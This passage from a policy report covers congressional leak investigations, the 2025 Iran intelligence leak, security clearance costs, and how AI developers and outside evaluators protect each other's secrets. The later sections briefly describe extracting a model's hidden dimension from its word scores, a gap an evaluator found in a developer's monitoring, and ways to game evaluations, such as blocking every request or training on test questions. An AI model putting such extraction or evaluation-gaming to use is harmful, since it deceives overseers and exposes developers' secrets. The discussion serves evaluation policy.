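In the second case, a former senior committee aide looked like a strong suspect. The aide had visited the room where Congress could read the secret papers, and had been in touch with all three of the article's reporters from just before the visit until shortly after publication. A former colleague had also accused the aide. Prosecutors obtained warrants to read the aide's emails. After an interview in 2020, they concluded that the aide "likely did not leak" the information. Phone records supported the aide's explanation that contact with two of the reporters had begun well before the leak, and the colleague turned out to have little basis for the accusation.

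Timing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Agencies often brief Congress on a subject when it is already in the news and reporters are calling everyone who might know about it. Whoever received the secret last then appears to have leaked it, and that is often Congress. A congressional aide may have been the source in either case, but the investigators couldn't establish that.

Leak investigations can also discourage oversight. DOJ OIG warned that demanding an aide's records merely because the aide read a document shortly before publication "risks chilling Congress's ability to conduct oversight". Such records can reveal which whistleblowers have contacted the aide. Prosecutors obtained 40 court orders that stopped phone and internet companies from disclosing the demands, and some orders lasted up to four years. In September 2024 the department began requiring prosecutors to notify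 the Attorney General before they demand such records, and to tell the judge when a secrecy order would keep Congress from learning of the demand.

### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

Researchers can't easily measure how often aides leak, because many investigations, like these four, end without identifying anyone, and investigators' choices affect which leakers they find. In the first Post investigation, they demanded the records of the 22 aides who had read the material but not those of the members who had also read it. They planned to consider the members only if the aides' records produced no suspect. If investigators usually start with staff, the solved cases will make staff look worse than members.

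The number of cleared aides is also unpublished. A 2010 law requires the president to report how many executive-branch employees and contractors hold clearances. Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer proposed an amendment, which POGO reprints, to extend the report to congressional employees, but the House did not consider it.

Even with both numbers, comparing leaks per person would be misleading, because an intelligence analyst may read hundreds of secret documents in a week, while a House aide may read a few in a year. The useful figure would be leaks per document read, but no agency publishes the information needed to calculate it.

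### The 2025 leak about Iran

In June 2025 the Trump administration decided to share less intelligence with Congress after a leak that nobody had traced to Congress. American forces had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump claimed to have "obliterated" them. The leaked report, an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, suggested that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months.

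Axios' *Trump stops sharing* (2025) reported that officials put the assessment on CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress, late on the following Monday. CNN and then The New York Times published parts of it the next afternoon. An administration source complained to Axios that material posted on CAPNET leaked almost immediately. Axios also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats.

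The agency wrote the assessment within about a day of the attack, so anyone in the Pentagon or Congress who read it did so shortly before the press reports. Seven people briefed on the assessment told CNN about it. NPR attributed its information to anonymous "U.S. officials" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon chief*, 2025), a phrase reporters use more often for the executive branch than for Congress.

Good Morning America (2025) noted that the administration had not publicly alleged that the leak came through CAPNET. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House intelligence committee jointly asked for a prosecution if investigators found the culprit, but wrote that they were "aware of no evidence suggesting who was the source" (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford, Himes Request AG Bondi, FBI Director Patel Respond to Alleged Leak*, 2025). So when the administration restricted Congress's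 access, it had given the public a suspicious sequence of events but no proof.

Grayer reported in *House GOP leadership discussing new ways to limit classified information* that one idea was to confine such material to the Gang of Eight and key committee chairs. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that more than a million people in the executive branch were cleared for top-secret reports. That figure doesn't show how many had read the leaked report, and the White House said very few had. Another Democrat on the committee, Houlahan (2025), reminded the Director of National Intelligence of a "significant breach of security" by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had sent details of planned strikes in Yemen to a chat group that mistakenly included a journalist.

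Some Republican members agreed with the administration. Michael Guest, who chaired the House ethics committee, told CNN that secrets shared with ordinary members quickly leaked. This was his opinion, not a documented case, but distrust can affect briefings even when it is undeserved. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the intelligence committee, said briefers had told the committee they were afraid to be fully honest because they didn't trust Congress to keep secrets.

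### The time and cost of clearing more aides

Vetting more aides would be slow but fairly cheap. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office testified that a top-secret clearance takes more than 200 days, 80% longer than the government's goal. An aide who applied when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 and waited 200 days would be cleared on 22 July. If the aide stayed for two years, the wait would take up more than a quarter of that time.

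Czyz's figure covers the whole government, so congressional aides may wait more or less time. In 2020 POGO had only anecdotal evidence of long delays for congressional staff, and the House has restricted access to the figures it has collected since then.

The government planned to replace the computer system it uses for vetting by 2019 and now expects to finish in 2027 or 2028, at a total cost of about $4.6 billion. More than four million people hold clearances, so adding a few hundred aides would hardly affect the system's cost. In recent years the government has charged agencies a little over $5,000 for each top-secret investigation. At $5,500 each, vetting one aide for every representative would cost about $2.4 million, roughly a quarter of CAISI's annual budget. Secure reading rooms and security staff would cost extra.

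### What an AI developer could lose

A developer has most to fear from the theft of its model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

Training methods are easier to take away, because an examiner can remember them. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of improvements could match a model's performance with about 35% of the computing power otherwise needed (0.5^1.5).

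Examiners also see ways to attack the model and, in cyber tests, ways to attack other people's software. If a method of evading a model's filter leaks, the developer can usually repair the filter once it learns of the leak. A leaked flaw in a power station's control software is more dangerous, because operators may take months to install a fix. A leak of private test questions is easier to remedy, though experts may take months to write a good replacement set.

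Even limited access can reveal a design secret. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary and calculates those scores from a shorter list of internal numbers. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and the list has 4,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects the scores for enough different prompts can therefore work out the length of the list. Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used this method on commercial models in 2024.

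Examiners want these word scores because rare behaviour is much easier to measure with them. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement between developer and evaluator could plausibly deal with the risk. They also suggest software might detect the attack, since it requires an unusually systematic set of prompts.

### Secrets that other examiners have lost

AI reviews are too new to show how often examiners leak. Charnock and colleagues discuss the danger in their September paper but give no example of a leak from an AI review. Only two embedded assessments had taken place by then. Even if neither led to a leak, that wouldn't rule out a high risk, because if the chance of a leak were 78% per review, two reviews would still both pass without one about one time in twenty.

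Older regulators have lost companies' secrets. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and accessed documents about the BioNTech and Pfizer coronavirus vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The agency held its own copies, which the companies' security could not protect.

An examiner's secrets can also leak to the company it examines. The board that oversees the accountants of American public companies inspects a selection of each accounting firm's audits. From 2015, current and former board staff told the firm KPMG which of its audits the board planned to inspect. One of them had left the board for a job at KPMG. The firm reviewed the work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. An AI developer that obtained an examiner's test questions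 could cheat in much the same way.

Developers already lose secrets in ways that don't involve examiners. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology. A fair assessment of the risk from examiners would compare it with the risk from the thousands of employees who already have some access.

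### Safeguards during a review

Most of the safeguards in the table come from Charnock and colleagues' September paper, which draws on banking, nuclear inspection and other fields. Each makes some kinds of loss less likely but usually makes the examiner's work harder.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it costs the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed laptops | Copying of files; theft through the examiner's own network | Loss of familiar tools; the developer can watch the work |
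| Supervised reading rooms | Photographing or removing papers | Slow reading; little chance to check outside sources |
| Logging | Unnoticed browsing; logs also help to trace a leak | The developer can see what the examiner suspects |
| Least-privilege access, limited to what the task needs | Exposure to unrelated secrets | Problems outside the agreed subject may stay hidden |
| Screening of notes before they leave | Accidental removal of secrets | The developer learns early what the examiner has found |
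| Personnel vetting | Access for people with hidden ties to a rival or foreign state | Delay; possible loss of foreign experts |
| Cooling-off periods | Taking knowledge straight to a competitor | Fewer job options, so fewer people may want the work |
| Encrypted test arrangements | The developer seeing the questions, or the examiner seeing the weights | Usually limited to tests fixed in advance |

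With these protections, deep access at the developer's office can be safer than more limited access from outside. A remote examiner needs passwords or digital keys, and an attacker who stole them from a poorly protected evaluator might be able to reach the model. On-site inspection avoids much of that danger. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may have to read source code on a secured computer, with a record of every visit.

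But an examiner working on site may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, or hear things that employees would not put in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating examiners away from work unrelated to the review. This is a sensible way to protect a secret product plan, but it could also keep examiners from hearing about problems nobody has written down.

Least-privilege access is hard to get right because an examiner often doesn't know in advance which file matters. At Anthropic, METR's employee found the gap in monitoring only by learning how the company labelled its internal traffic. An examiner with access only to documents about the monitors might have missed it. The paper recommends giving examiners the same access as employees who do similar work, which limits exposure without letting the developer draw up a narrower list for examiners.

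A secret can also get out through a court. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could similarly order an AI evaluator to hand over its notes. A contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse.

### Examiners who join a competitor

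Examiners can remember a training method even if they see it only on a secure laptop or in a reading room. Few people can do this work, and the employers who most want to hire them are often rivals of the company they have just examined. Even an honest examiner who took such a job would find it hard to forget which approaches had failed, and could save the new employer months of experiments.

American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the job, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. That rule mainly keeps examiners from being lenient toward a future employer. To protect trade secrets, an AI rule would have to cover the developer's competitors as well. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions, an examiner could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

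Such a restriction would be difficult to impose by contract in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, because the state refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a job with a competitor. A confidentiality agreement would still apply, but the developer would have to discover and prove that the former examiner had broken it. Congress could create a cooling-off period by law, as it did for bank examiners. A one-year period would protect a developer fairly well because AI changes quickly, but some of the best candidates would probably refuse the work unless somebody paid them to wait.

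### Keeping the examiner's tests secret

Requiring outside evaluators to test a model through the developer's own servers helps protect the developer, but the developer can then record every question and train its next model on the answers. In cyber tests, the questions may also contain sensitive government information.

Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when the evaluator needs something that the model's owner wants to keep from it. Training data is an example, because the owner guards it and the evaluator needs it to interpret a score. The owner may also need something that the evaluator wants to keep secret. For example, it may need proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and checking may mean looking at the test questions. When both problems exist, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem.

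The paper compares the danger to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company's cars contained software that recognised an official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it normally knows when an evaluator is testing its model and controls the model throughout.

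A developer can sometimes cheat just by knowing how an evaluator calculates scores. For example, if the evaluator measured only the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocked, the developer could score 100% by blocking every request.

Evaluators have few good ways to keep their questions secret from the developers whose models they test. ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, has a fully private set of questions, but its makers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set because of the risk that the private questions would be exposed. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any record of what those customers send, but an evaluator can't easily check this. The European Commission can now order a developer to switch off its logging during an evaluation. But in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on cryptographic methods to guarantee that a developer was keeping no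 logs.

Keeping test methods secret can also limit what evaluators find. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think more access and information could give evaluators much of the same benefit while keeping them independent. They also want the public to be able to judge an evaluator's quality, and suggest that an accreditation body could check the evaluator's methods in private.

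Encryption might eventually protect both sides. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a score. The versions Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still let the developer see the whole test. Another method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the result comes out. In an early demonstration, researchers could run only standard benchmark tests this way, and the evaluator learned the model's architecture. An enclave also doesn't help an examiner who needs to interview an engineer or follow up on an odd transcript.

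A simpler measure would be to give each version of a model an arbitrary identification code. An evaluator could check that the developer was selling the same version it had submitted for testing, without learning anything about how the model works. Until cryptography could prove that the versions matched, evaluators would have to trust the developer to apply the codes honestly.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral third party that could see both the model and the tests and pass on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. A government testing body could fill this role if both sides trusted it. But it would hold the model and the tests in one place, where a single break-in could expose both.
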